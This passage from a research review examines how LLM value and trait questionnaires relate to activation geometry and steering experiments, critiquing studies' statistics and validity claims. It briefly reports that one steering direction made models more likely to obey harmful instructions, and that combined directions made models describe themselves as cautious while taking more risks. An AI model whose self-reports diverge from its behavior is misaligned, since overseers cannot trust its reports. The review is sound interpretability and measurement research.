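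This relationship is between two overall scores, each comparing a model with the students, so it doesn't show whether traits that are close together in a model's activations are also close together in its answers. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the directions correlate with the human structure at 0.66 and the answers at 0.81. If both figures covered the same pairs of subscales, the correlation between directions and answers could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.98. Comparing two matrices that the study already produced would give the actual value.

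Hsu and colleagues compare the probes directly with the answers in two models, using the 21 pairs of whole questionnaires and keeping track of which questionnaire in each pair served as the persona. The two sets of correlations agree at 0.94 in Llama 8B Instruct and 0.84 in Qwen 14B Base. These are the study's only direct matches between an answer structure and an activation structure. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because the probes were trained on the students' questionnaire data. If both the probes and the model's answers reproduce the human pattern, they will tend to agree with each other. Directions from ordinary conversation would be a better test because they are not fitted to questionnaire data.

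Even a close match would not show that the directions cause the answers. Hsu and colleagues say their results do not establish causation, and they describe their steering experiments as exploratory.

The same design would work for values. Researchers could put some of a real person's PVQ answers in the prompt, ask the model to fill in the rest, and compare the resulting correlations with the cosines between value directions. Unlike these seven questionnaires, the PVQ is based on a theory, Schwartz's, that predicts in advance which values should oppose each other.

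### Causal graphs of values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study values using both answers and activations. But they use the activations only to produce more varied answers, so the paper has no value structure from the activations to compare with the one from the answers.

One study put questions from ValueBench, a psychometric benchmark, to two instruct models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. A typical question is whether one should always be nice to others. The model wrote a short thought, then answered yes or no, while playing a person with a given name, gender, job and personality type. Each answer counted as +1, −1 or 0, and a value's score was the average over its questions. The study combined 101 roles (including a blank one) with 25 sparse autoencoder features, strengthened one at a time, which produced 2,525 sets of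 scores for 17 values in each model.

Kang and colleagues use the Peter-Clark algorithm to turn these scores into a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first changes the second. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of values. It removes a link if the two values become statistically independent once it holds other values constant, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. For example, if achievement and resilience were related only because both depend on positive coping, they would be unrelated among sets of scores with the same level of positive coping, and the algorithm would remove their link.

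The standard version of this method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects several values at once, but the roles are such a factor. On average, a role prompt changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Two values can therefore change together because both depend on the role, and the algorithm may draw an arrow between them even if neither affects the other. The arrows are safer to read as statistical associations than as causes.

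Kang and colleagues compare these graphs with a reference graph that is supposed to represent human values. They had GPT-4o write it from a list of the 17 values, not from human data, and told it to use principles such as Schwartz's theory and common sense. Only one of the 17, achievement, shares a name with one of Schwartz's ten values. The list includes anxiety disorder and resilience, which are not values in his sense, so his theory gives little guidance on most of the arrows.

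Kang and colleagues tested the graphs with 25 new roles and new questions. When a role changed one value, they checked whether the values downstream of it in the graph also changed.

| Model | Graph | Values downstream that changed | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | From the model's answers | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Written by GPT-4o | 51% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B-IT | From the model's answers | 57% | 47% |
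| Llama3-8B-IT | Written by GPT-4o | 45% | 50% |

The graphs from the models' answers predict changes moderately well, and the pattern was the same when Kang and colleagues changed activations instead of roles. The values downstream in GPT-4o's graph changed less often than the others. Graphs that Gemma and Llama wrote for themselves predicted the models' answers no better. This is evidence that a model's description of how values are related can differ from how its own answers vary.

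Kang and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' value structures differ substantially from human ones, but the comparison includes no human data to support this. A graph calculated from people's answers to the same questions might look just as different from GPT-4o's.

The test also counts a value as changed whether its score rises or falls. In Schwartz's theory, a change in benevolence should move universalism, its neighbor, and achievement, its opposite, in different directions. The test would count both changes as correct predictions. The study can therefore show that values are connected, but not which ones are compatible and which conflict, the distinction that defines the Schwartz circle.

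### Conflicting findings on instruction tuning

Hsu and colleagues found that geometry became more human-like after instruction tuning in larger models, with an average increase of 0.46 for base and instruct pairs with at least 7 billion parameters and only 0.02 for smaller pairs. Two other studies seem to contradict this. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the match between the difference-in-means directions and the Schwartz circle fell from 0.46 to 0.24 after instruction tuning in Qwen3.5-9B. Yu and colleagues found that the effect on moral foundations varied by model family. Care became easier to separate from the baseline in Llama 3.1 8B, but all five foundations became harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

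Yu and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models measures how far posts about each foundation are from a baseline, not the structure of how the foundations relate to each other. Instruction tuning could halve all five distances without changing which foundations are close together, so their result is compatible with either of the other two results.

Differences between models can't fully explain the studies' conflicting results either, since two of the studies include Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruct version separates moral foundations less well than its base version, but has a much more human-like geometry for psychological traits (0.42, compared with at most 0.14 for any base model). Instruction tuning thus seems to have opposite effects depending on what researchers measure.

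Persona prompts probably best explain the rise that Hsu and colleagues found. Their directions depend on the model acting out a described personality, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such descriptions. Abootorabi and colleagues use ready-made answers, which the model only has to read, so a base model doesn't have the same disadvantage. The probe results fit this explanation, since base and instruct versions have similar slopes. But if the probes mostly read the persona's answers from the prompt, this similarity is weak evidence about what the models have learned. Better role-play also can't explain why geometry falls in the other study.

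The contrast with neutral answers could explain why the match with the circle fell in the study by Abootorabi and colleagues. An instruct model has learned which answers people prefer, so its activations may also reflect how acceptable each answer is. An answer in favor of power might seem less acceptable than its neutral counterpart, and one in favor of benevolence more acceptable. Subtracting the average direction would not remove this effect, because it differs between values. The match fell for every method based on activation differences and for the raw activations, so no single extraction method is responsible. However, all of them used the same texts, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

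The reference structures also differ in how much they depend on desirability. Many of the traits that Hsu and colleagues study are clearly desirable or undesirable, such as life satisfaction and loneliness. People who score high on one desirable trait often score high on others, so a model that separated good traits from bad ones could match much of the human structure. If instruction tuning strengthens that distinction, the geometry would become more human-like by this measure. The same change would help much less with the Schwartz circle, where people consider every value worth pursuing and the oppositions are between different goals. Controlling for people's ratings of how desirable each trait is would test this.

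No study has directly tested these explanations, and they could all be partly true. An experiment could extract directions for Schwartz's values from one pair of base and instruct models, once from persona conversations and once from ready-made answers. If tuning improved the match with Schwartz's circle only for the persona directions, role-play would be the likely cause. If tuning reduced the match with both methods, the studies would more likely differ because of the reference structure or because one measures values and the other personality traits.

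## What happens to questionnaire answers when value directions are changed

A model's answers and activations could show the same structure even if its value directions had no influence on the answers. Steering can test for that influence. If the benevolence direction represents benevolence, adding it should raise the model's scores for benevolence and the neighboring value, universalism, and lower its score for the opposing value, achievement. Subtracting it should have the opposite effects.

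For small changes, steering toward value *i* changes the score for value *j* by roughly

*change in score j = α (gⱼ · vᵢ)*

where *vᵢ* is the direction for value *i*, and *gⱼ* is the direction in which the activations have to move for score *j* to rise fastest. If each *gⱼ* matches the value direction *vⱼ*, the effects follow the cosines between the value directions, so on a perfect circle the opposite value would fall as much as the steered one rises. If the *gⱼ* point elsewhere, the value directions could form a perfect circle and steering would still not produce this pattern.

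### Raising a value's score on the PVQ

Han and colleagues tested whether steering a model toward a value raises that value's score. They added each value's direction at every token in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged the change in score over Schwartz's ten values. PVQ scores rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, and the effect was largest in the middle layers. For the main experiments, they used a strength of 4, the largest that kept the drop in MMLU score within their limit. They chose the layer by its effect on the PVQ, so the PVQ gains are probably a little too high.

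They compared their two directions for each value: the "ordinary" one, from responses without special instructions, and the "prompted" one, from responses under an instruction to prioritize the value. They also removed each direction's overlap with the other. The table shows the average gain in the steered value's score.

| Direction | PVQ ratings (1 to 6), English | PVQ ratings, average of five languages | Free text (0 to 10), English | Free text, average of five languages |
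|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Ordinary, without the overlap | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

The directions come from English text, but they also work on translated questionnaires. The ordinary directions raised PVQ ratings by 1.29 points in Korean, 1.37 in Chinese, 2.05 in French and 2.13 in Spanish, so they probably do more than promote certain English words.

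Steering seems to change which rating the model picks more than it changes what the model writes about the same item. The gain in ratings is 1.86, or 37 percent of the rating scale's range, while the gain in free-text scores is 1.03, or 10 percent of that scale's range. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since GPT-4o scores the free text.

These gains don't show whether the effect is specific to the steered value, because a direction that made the model rate every portrait 1.86 points higher would produce the same gain. The prompted directions contain a component that has little to do with any one value. When Han and colleagues subtracted the ordinary direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48, and steering along their average made models much more likely to obey harmful instructions. Centered PVQ scores for all ten values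 would show how much of the gain is specific to the steered value.

Two of their other tests are better evidence that steering affects the chosen value specifically. In dilemmas that set two values against each other, steering moved the model's responses toward the chosen value. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering toward power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. The second result fits the opposition between power and benevolence in Schwartz's theory, though it covers only that pair of values.

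### Effects of one value's direction on the other nineteen

Abootorabi and colleagues tested the whole Schwartz circle by steering toward each of its twenty values in turn and measuring the effect on all twenty, which gives a 20 × 20 matrix. Each entry is the change in how often the model chooses the answer that fits the measured value over a neutral one. They held out a tenth of each value's 200 questions for testing, so each entry is based on about 20 questions, and one changed answer can move it by about five percentage points. They therefore have to look for the circle's pattern across the 380 entries where the steered and measured values differ.

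Some directions have strong effects on everything, and some values are easy to raise whatever the direction. To remove both tendencies, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of each row and column. Suppose steering has these effects, in percentage points:

| Steering toward | Effect on universalism | Effect on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +8 | +4 |
| Power | +3 | +5 |

The row averages are 6 and 4, the column averages are 5.5 and 4.5, and the overall average is 5. Subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall one leaves

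| Steering toward | Effect on universalism | Effect on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Power | −1.5 | +1.5 |

After the subtraction, a negative entry can mean that the opposing value fell or only that it rose less than average. The negative entries look like the opposition that Schwartz predicts, but steering raised every value in the first table. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering "suppresses" opposing values, which can only be checked using the effects before the subtraction.

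Three scores measure how well the adjusted matrix matches the circle. The first multiplies each entry by the predicted similarity of the two values, *cos(k × 18°)*, where *k* is the number of steps between them, and averages the results. It is higher when the effects are large as well as correctly ordered. The second is a rank correlation with Schwartz's groups, where transfer should be greatest within a group and least between opposing groups. The third averages the entries at each distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and measures how consistently the averages fall with distance.

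The methods based on activation differences did better than the optimized vectors on all three scores. On the distance score, the difference-based methods reached 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the optimized vectors scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama. Each distance score is a rank correlation over only ten distances and has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the low scores among the difference-based methods are weak evidence by themselves.

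The central claim is that a method's match with the circle predicts this transfer better than its gain on the steered value does. The table shows both measures for each method. "Gain" is the average increase on the steered value, in percentage points, and "match" is the rank correlation between the vectors' cosines and the circle.

| Method | Type | Qwen gain | Qwen match | Llama gain | Llama match |
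|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activation differences | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| SAS | Activation differences | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| OPT | Optimized for answers | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | Optimized for answers | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
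| COLD-Steer | Optimized for answers | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

Across these 14 cases, the first transfer score correlates at 0.84 with the match with the circle and at 0.78 with the gain, a difference of 0.06. For the score that uses Schwartz's groups, the difference is larger, at 0.18. But the two predictors also correlate with each other, at 0.82 by the figures in the table. With predictors this similar, 14 cases are far too few for a difference of 0.06 to show which one predicts transfer better, and even 0.18 is doubtful.

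The claim that both kinds of method steer the target equally well is roughly true for Qwen but not for Llama. In Llama, three of the difference-based methods gain 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the optimized vectors gain 6.0 to 7.5. Weak steering also has small effects on other values, and noise can easily hide the order of those effects.

Comparing methods with similar gains avoids this problem. OPT and ODESteer gain almost the same amount in Qwen (9.6 and 9.7 points), but their distance scores are 0.08 and 0.33. In Llama, ODESteer gains 6.6 points, about as much as the optimized vectors, but its distance score is at least 0.43 while theirs are negative. These comparisons support the claim better than the pooled correlations do, though they depend mostly on ODESteer.

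Some of the transfer could also come from overlap in the source texts. Many arguments have more than one value label, so 9,324 arguments yielded about 25,500 question pairs, or 2.7 per argument. A test question about universalism may therefore use an argument that also contributed to the benevolence direction. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis of the directions with more single-label arguments and still found the difference between methods. Repeating the transfer test in the same way would show whether shared arguments affect its results.

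The transfer test measures which of two answers a model chooses to a question about a policy or an opinion. The model doesn't rate its own values, and it could choose arguments based on fairness more often without rating itself as someone who cares about fairness. The test shows that value directions can affect related choices in the order the theory predicts, but not that the same directions would reproduce the circular structure in PVQ scores.

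### Moral foundations, PVQ scores and political views

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along their directions for moral foundations and measured the effect on the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They calculated each rating as an average over the five answer options, weighted by the model's probabilities, so that even small shifts would show. To make strengths comparable between models, they expressed the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation:

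*ρ = α / typical activation length*

They tried seven strengths from −0.20 to 0.20 at every layer and fitted a straight line to the seven scores. Within this range, MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked. A layer passed their test if the line had a positive slope, explained at least 90 percent of the variance and was statistically significant. At least one layer passed for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The two failures were care and authority in the instruct version of Qwen3-30B.

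This test is less demanding than it sounds. Almost any smooth change looks linear over a small enough range, and even a random direction would probably have a positive slope at about half the layers. In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction would then quite easily pass at one of them. Linearity isn't automatic, since the fit was poor at some early layers. But comparing the size of the slope with the slopes of random directions would be more informative than counting passes.

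The slopes vary a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.41 in the base version and 1.42 in the instruct version. A slope of 1.42 means the strongest steering moves the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The slopes in Mistral 7B were 0.13 and 2.62, but in the Qwen models instruction tuning made steering two to four times less effective. These figures cover only each direction's effect on its own foundation, so they don't show whether steering toward care also raises the fairness score.

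Yu and colleagues also tested whether moral directions affect answers to other questionnaires. They steered the models along the difference between the average activations for care and authority, and gave them the PVQ-21, a short version of the PVQ. Moral psychology predicts that steering toward care will raise universalism and benevolence, and lower tradition and conformity. It also predicts a rise in self-transcendence, the broader group that includes the first two values, and a fall in conservation, which includes the other two.

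The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76 percent). These cases are not independent, because the scores for the broader groups are calculated from those of the basic values. For the four basic values alone, the sign was as predicted in 43 of 56 cases (77 percent). All four moved as predicted in eight of the 14 models, but in the base version of Mistral 7B they all moved in the opposite direction. Some correct signs come from tiny effects, such as the slope of −0.008 for conformity in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, which amounts to less than 0.002 points at the strongest setting.

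The result for politics is weaker. Yu and colleagues asked each model to place itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Steering toward care should make the answer more liberal, but it did so in only four of the 14 models. The answer didn't change in four others and became slightly more conservative in six. Their figures also give little support for the claim in the main text that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

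The PVQ-21 result is more useful for connecting the two theories than for testing Schwartz's circle. Benevolence and conformity are close together on the circle, so a direction from authority to care separates two nearby parts of it. If care corresponds to benevolence and universalism, and authority to tradition and conformity, the circle predicts that security will fall the most. Assuming that the conservation score is a simple average of its three values, the published slopes imply that security fell in only eight of the 14 models, which is hardly better than chance.

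### Steering personality traits and sparse features

Hsu and colleagues measured a full matrix of effects on questionnaire answers, but for psychological traits rather than values. They fitted one direction for each of the 16 traits with a regression on activations from the 272 students' profiles. They steered along each direction and recorded how the answers for every trait changed. After removing the row and column averages from the matrix, they compared the effects with the correlations between traits among the students.

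In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the match was 0.28 (p = 0.009) with the regression directions. It was 0.14 (p = 0.216) in a separate run with nine directions obtained by contrasting high and low levels of a trait. The difference may be due to chance or to the smaller number of directions. The regression directions also had an advantage because Hsu and colleagues fitted them to the students' data. Like the probes, these directions could have picked up links between traits from the students rather than the model.

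Steering had the strongest effects in the 3-billion-parameter instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, two of the models whose contrastive directions showed almost no human-like geometry. The effects also depended on the layer and on how Hsu and colleagues obtained the directions, and they did not grow steadily with model size. These results make it hard to claim a stable relationship between geometry and steering.

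Another way to steer is to strengthen single directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, as Kang and colleagues did. Abootorabi and colleagues summarize the result as steering with fewer side effects. By Schwartz's theory, though, a good value direction should have some side effects. A direction that raised benevolence without changing universalism or power would not behave like benevolence in people. Kang and colleagues' test ignores whether a change is an increase or a decrease, so it can't distinguish the side effects the theory predicts from unwanted ones.

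For moral foundations, Yu and colleagues combined the ten dictionary directions closest to each foundation's own direction. In 17 of 20 comparisons, the combination had a steeper slope than the original direction. The combinations also sometimes did more damage to the model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest setting lowered the MMLU score by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the original directions. Part of the larger effect could therefore come from disturbing the model more rather than isolating the foundation better.

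### Self-reports and behavior

A questionnaire is useful mainly if its scores help predict what the respondent does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction in a model's internal representations can change both its questionnaire answers and its behavior. They studied risk-taking rather than values, in four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon, in which the player can earn more by continuing but faces a growing risk of losing. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire, scored for a risk-taking profile, and with DOSPERT, which asks directly about willingness to do risky things.

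Their nine methods derive directions from four kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risk in the game, the model's own choices in the game, descriptions of a risk-taking person, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. They measured the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction, then divided it by the standard deviation of that difference for random directions. They counted an effect only if it differed from the random average by more than 3.5 of these standard deviations, with the intended sign. The table combines the two kinds of personality description.

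| Source of the direction | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality profiles | 0 of 40 tests passed; medians 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 passed; medians 6.6 and 8.9 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 passed; median 6.2 | 24 of 32 passed; medians 6.9 (personality) and 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 passed; median 42.1 | Median 1.8, within the range of random directions |

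Directions from descriptions changed what the models reported but not how they played, even when the steering was up to eight times as strong. Directions from the models' choices changed how they played but not what they reported. Only directions from instructions changed both, and much of their effect on behavior came from simpler cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues, 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained.

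The directions that change self-reports are almost at right angles to those that change behavior. Each kind kept 92 to 102 percent of its effect after the researchers removed its overlap with the other. They could therefore combine one of each to push both self-reports and behavior toward more risk, or reverse one of them. When they reversed one, the models described themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or as risk-seeking while taking fewer, in 69 to 89 percent of the combinations.

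The directions from the models' choices aren't a general disposition toward risk either, and may encode little more than how many cards to turn over in one game. The researchers built them by separating situations in which the model turned over many cards from those in which it turned over few, so a strong effect on the number of cards is almost guaranteed. In the other game, these directions kept only 7 percent of their effect.

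For value questionnaires, this means a direction can raise a PVQ score without changing the corresponding behavior. The MACHIAVELLI result from Han and colleagues suggests this doesn't always happen, since their power and benevolence directions changed both questionnaire answers and choices in games. Their directions come from responses to thousands of real user messages, not from short descriptions of a person, which may be why they also affect choices in games. Risk-taking may also be a harder case, because even in people it varies between areas of life. Testing both kinds of direction on the same questionnaires and games would help decide between these explanations.

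### Changing an answer and normally producing it

Even a large and specific steering effect leaves open whether the model uses the direction when nobody is steering. Suppose a model's benevolence rating depends on the sum of two numbers in its activations:

*rating = a₁ + a₂*

On ordinary prompts, *a₁* varies and *a₂* is always zero, so only *a₁* explains why the model rates itself higher under one prompt than another. But adding 1 to either number raises the rating by 1, so we can't tell them apart by steering.

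In the PVQ experiments, Han and colleagues removed from the prompted directions everything that overlapped with the ordinary ones. What was left still raised PVQ ratings by 1.31 points in English. This remainder is at right angles to the ordinary direction, which separates value-laden from other responses when the model has no special instructions. The same rating can therefore rise through at least two different changes in the activations, and the change along the remainder may play little part in the model's ordinary answers.

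Abootorabi and colleagues explain that optimization can produce any vector that yields the desired answer, whether or not it matches how the model represents the value. If an answer depends only on the first of three numbers, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −5) all change it equally. But the cosine between the first vector and either of the others is 0.20, and the cosine between the second and third is 0.04. Optimized vectors for benevolence and universalism could similarly both work and still look unrelated. The extra numbers may also raise or lower the scores for other values in no particular order, which would explain the poor transfer. Failing to find the circle among such vectors is therefore weak evidence about how the model organizes values.

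Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model needs it. If *v* has length 1, the researcher can replace each activation with

*a − (a · v)v*

and see whether the differences between the model's answers under different personas shrink. In the example above, removing *a₁* would make all the ratings the same, while removing *a₂* would change nothing. The test can still miss a direction that matters, because a model may carry the same information in several places and use another copy when one is gone.

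Researchers can also replace the component along a value direction in one run with the component from another. For example, they could take the benevolence component from a run in which the model plays a caring person and put it into a run in which it plays an ambitious one. If benevolence and universalism ratings rise toward those of the caring persona, and achievement falls, the direction carries some of what normally distinguishes the two sets of answers. This method is better in one respect than adding an arbitrary multiple of the direction, because every component comes from activations the model produced itself. Repeating it for all the values would give a matrix of effects on PVQ scores, which researchers could compare with the correlations among the same model's unsteered scores.

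## What agreement and mismatch say about a benchmark

A study could find the same circle in both a model's answers and its value directions, in only one of them, or in neither. What each result means for a benchmark depends on what makes a test valid, and psychologists disagree about that.

### What makes a test valid

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, the outcome that its users want to predict. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks, for example, uses the scores only to predict how well they will work. Psychologists often have no such criterion, and neither do researchers who study the values of language models.

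Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain what to do in that situation. In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The case for anxiety becomes much stronger if the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but not with the students' career aims.

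Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the laws that connect a construct, such as anxiety, with other constructs and with observations. In the network for a value benchmark, Schwartz's circle connects the values with each other, and the observations are answers, behavior and activations. The benchmark's designers would have to state what they mean when they say a model "values" benevolence, and which observations should follow from it. If they mean a priority that the model has without any persona, they can't rely on evidence about the personas it plays.

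Cronbach and Meehl also want to know to what degree a test measures its construct, not just whether it is valid. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of its reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation would apply to a benevolence score that correlated at 0.40 with a habit of choosing high ratings. They also recommend observing how people arrive at their answers, because a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the students often misread the questions. Researchers can similarly observe a language model's activations while it answers.

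Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that agreement is more convincing the more the methods differ. A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. In one example from 1934, students' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings apparently depended more on the method than on the trait.

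To apply their approach to values, a researcher could give a model the PVQ under many personas. For each persona, the researcher would also project the model's activations in ordinary conversation onto the ten value directions. This would give twenty scores per persona and 190 correlations, which should meet four requirements:

- The questionnaire score and the activation score for the same value correlate clearly.
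- They correlate more strongly than, for example, the questionnaire score for benevolence and the activation score for power.
- They also correlate more strongly than the questionnaire scores for two different values.
- The values are related in the same pattern within each method and across methods.

Comparing two similarity matrices tests only the last of these, and only in part. Suppose a researcher accidentally reversed every value direction. The cosines would stay the same, because

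*cos(−u, −v) = cos(u, v)*

The matrix from the activations could therefore match the one from the answers perfectly, even if the activation score for benevolence fell whenever the questionnaire score rose. Moving every value halfway around the circle would have the same effect. Only correlating the two scores for each value would reveal the error.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

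For a value benchmark, this means that models must have priorities and that differences in those priorities must cause the differences in scores. The values don't need to form a circle, so a benevolence score could be valid in a model where benevolence and universalism were unrelated. Even a perfect circle wouldn't validate the scores if the persona's wording changed the ratings without changing any priority. Steering experiments come closer to testing whether priorities cause the scores than matrix comparisons do, although a direction that can change an answer isn't necessarily what normally produces it. If the benchmark compares different models, its users also need evidence that differences between the models' priorities cause the differences in their scores, which steering a single model can't provide.

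### Structure in both answers and activations

If directions from ordinary conversation have the same structure as the questionnaire answers, the questionnaire's categories probably correspond to distinctions that the model makes elsewhere. That would be a reason to average the items for each value and to expect opposing values to move in different directions.

The match could also come from something both methods share, such as a persona, a general sense of what is desirable, or knowledge of which values people tend to mention together. The best observed case of a match is the instruct version of Qwen 14B. Hsu and colleagues found a human-like structure in it with both methods, but they measured psychological traits rather than values and used personas in both measurements. Their result therefore gives little support to a benchmark of the values a model expresses without a persona.

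### Structure only in the answers

A benchmark may be right even when the model's internal directions don't match it. Too few texts, a badly chosen layer or a nonlinear encoding could each keep the directions from showing a structure that the model uses when it answers. For instance, the base version of Qwen 14B gave structured answers, but its directions had almost no human-like geometry, perhaps because the model didn't play the persona when writing freely.

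If the value structure comes from the scoring rule, or from the model role-playing a value named in the prompt, that counts against the benchmark. A user might then expect oppositions between values that the model doesn't show elsewhere.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the problem could be in either test or in the idea of the construct. A third method, such as having the model choose between conflicting goals, can help locate the problem. If those choices showed the same oppositions as the model's benchmark answers, the internal directions would be the more likely source of the mismatch.

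### Structure only in the activations

When a structure shows up more strongly in the probes' predictions than in the model's answers, the benchmark may be missing something real. In Llama 1B Instruct, for example, correlations between the probes' predictions were much stronger than those between the model's answers, perhaps partly because the answers had to be whole numbers. Scoring the answers more finely might fix this.

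But weakly structured answers may also be accurate, because a model could represent the conflict between benevolence and achievement without the conflict affecting its choices. Researchers could check whether the conflict shows in the model's behavior. If it does, but doesn't show in the answers, the questionnaire is failing to measure it.

More fundamentally, a supervised probe can learn a value structure from its training labels, so the structure it finds may not belong to the model at all. If so, a mismatch with the benchmark is not evidence for or against the benchmark.

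### Structure in neither

If a model has no organized values, a benchmark that finds no structure in it is working properly. But the benchmark's users shouldn't then interpret the scores as they would a person's, because a "benevolence" score that is unrelated to the scores for universalism and power is only an average of a few ratings.

Both measurements might also be too noisy, or the model's values might be organized in a way Schwartz's theory doesn't describe. Repeating the questionnaire and recomputing the directions from a new sample of texts would show how noisy the measurements are. If both proved reliable, it would make more sense to look for a different set of values, as Ye and colleagues did, than to collect more answers to the PVQ.

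Llama 1B Instruct comes close to this case too, because its directions had no measurable human-like geometry and the correlations in its answers were weak. Whether it counts as having structure "only in the activations" or "in neither" depends on whether one uses probes or directions to examine the activations.

### The meaning of the words as an explanation

The most serious alternative explanation for agreement is that answers and activations both reflect what the words mean. Psychologists have raised the same concern about people. *Predicting Survey Responses*, an early paper on the semantic theory of survey response, points out that anyone who agrees with "Today is Monday" will probably agree as strongly with "Tomorrow is Tuesday". The two answers correlate because of what the sentences mean rather than because of an underlying attitude. Similarly, someone who likes working at a company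 will probably say they don't want to leave.

*Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* reports that in earlier studies, semantics explained up to 86 percent of the variance in the correlation matrices of leadership questionnaires. That is the highest figure, from one field, so it isn't an estimate for value questionnaires, but it shows that an orderly correlation matrix can be largely predictable before anyone answers a question.

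Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, had language models judge the similarity of questionnaire items. GPT-4 rated pairs of items from −1 (opposite meanings) to 1 (identical meanings), and a clustering algorithm used these ratings to group the items of 43 questionnaires. The algorithm put about 66 percent of the items in their intended category, compared with 48 percent when it used BERT, a much older language model, and 32 percent by chance.

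They also compared the ratings with published correlations between people's scores on eight psychological dimensions, including positive mood, anxiety-related inhibition and general distress. When they measured the similarity between two dimensions as the average rating of all the item pairs between them, the similarities correlated with the human correlations at 0.41. When they used medians instead, the correlation was 0.73.

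Eight dimensions give only 28 pairs, and the large difference between averages and medians makes the strength of the relationship uncertain. GPT-4's ratings may also reflect what it had read about these traits, not just the wording. But the ratings recovered part of the human structure without using activations or people's answers. Hamada and colleagues conclude that language models internalize relationships between psychological concepts. For a value benchmark, the same result means that recovering the relationships between values is weak evidence of a model's priorities.

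Overlap in meaning can explain why neighboring values are similar more easily than why others are opposed. Items about benevolence and universalism overlap because both values concern the welfare of others. Benevolence and achievement don't contradict each other, since a person can want both. Schwartz attributes their opposition to the consequences of pursuing them. Opposing pairs are therefore a better test than neighbors, provided the opposition is stronger than centering alone would create. Even then, a model could have learned the opposition from stories that contrast caring characters with ambitious ones.

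How much agreement should change one's confidence in a benchmark depends on how likely the agreement would be under the alternative explanation:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the benchmark measures priorities / chance of agreement if it measures only meaning)*

Suppose a benchmark is equally likely to measure priorities or only meaning. If the chance of agreement is 80 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, finding agreement raises the probability that the benchmark measures priorities from 50 to just 57 percent. If a control lowered the 60 percent to 20, the same finding would raise that probability to 80 percent.

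### Controls for meaning

One control is to measure how similar the items are and remove the effect of that similarity statistically. *Measuring the menu, not the food* recommends measuring similarity to check whether a nomological network comes simply from similar wording. When Hsu and colleagues applied this control, their results barely changed, but the control is only as good as the measure of similarity. Suppose shared meaning completely explains a correlation of 0.49 between two structures, each of which correlates at 0.7 with the true similarity in meaning. If the measure correlates at only 0.5 with the true similarity, controlling for it lowers the correlation only to 0.42, so most of the effect of meaning remains and could be mistaken for something else.

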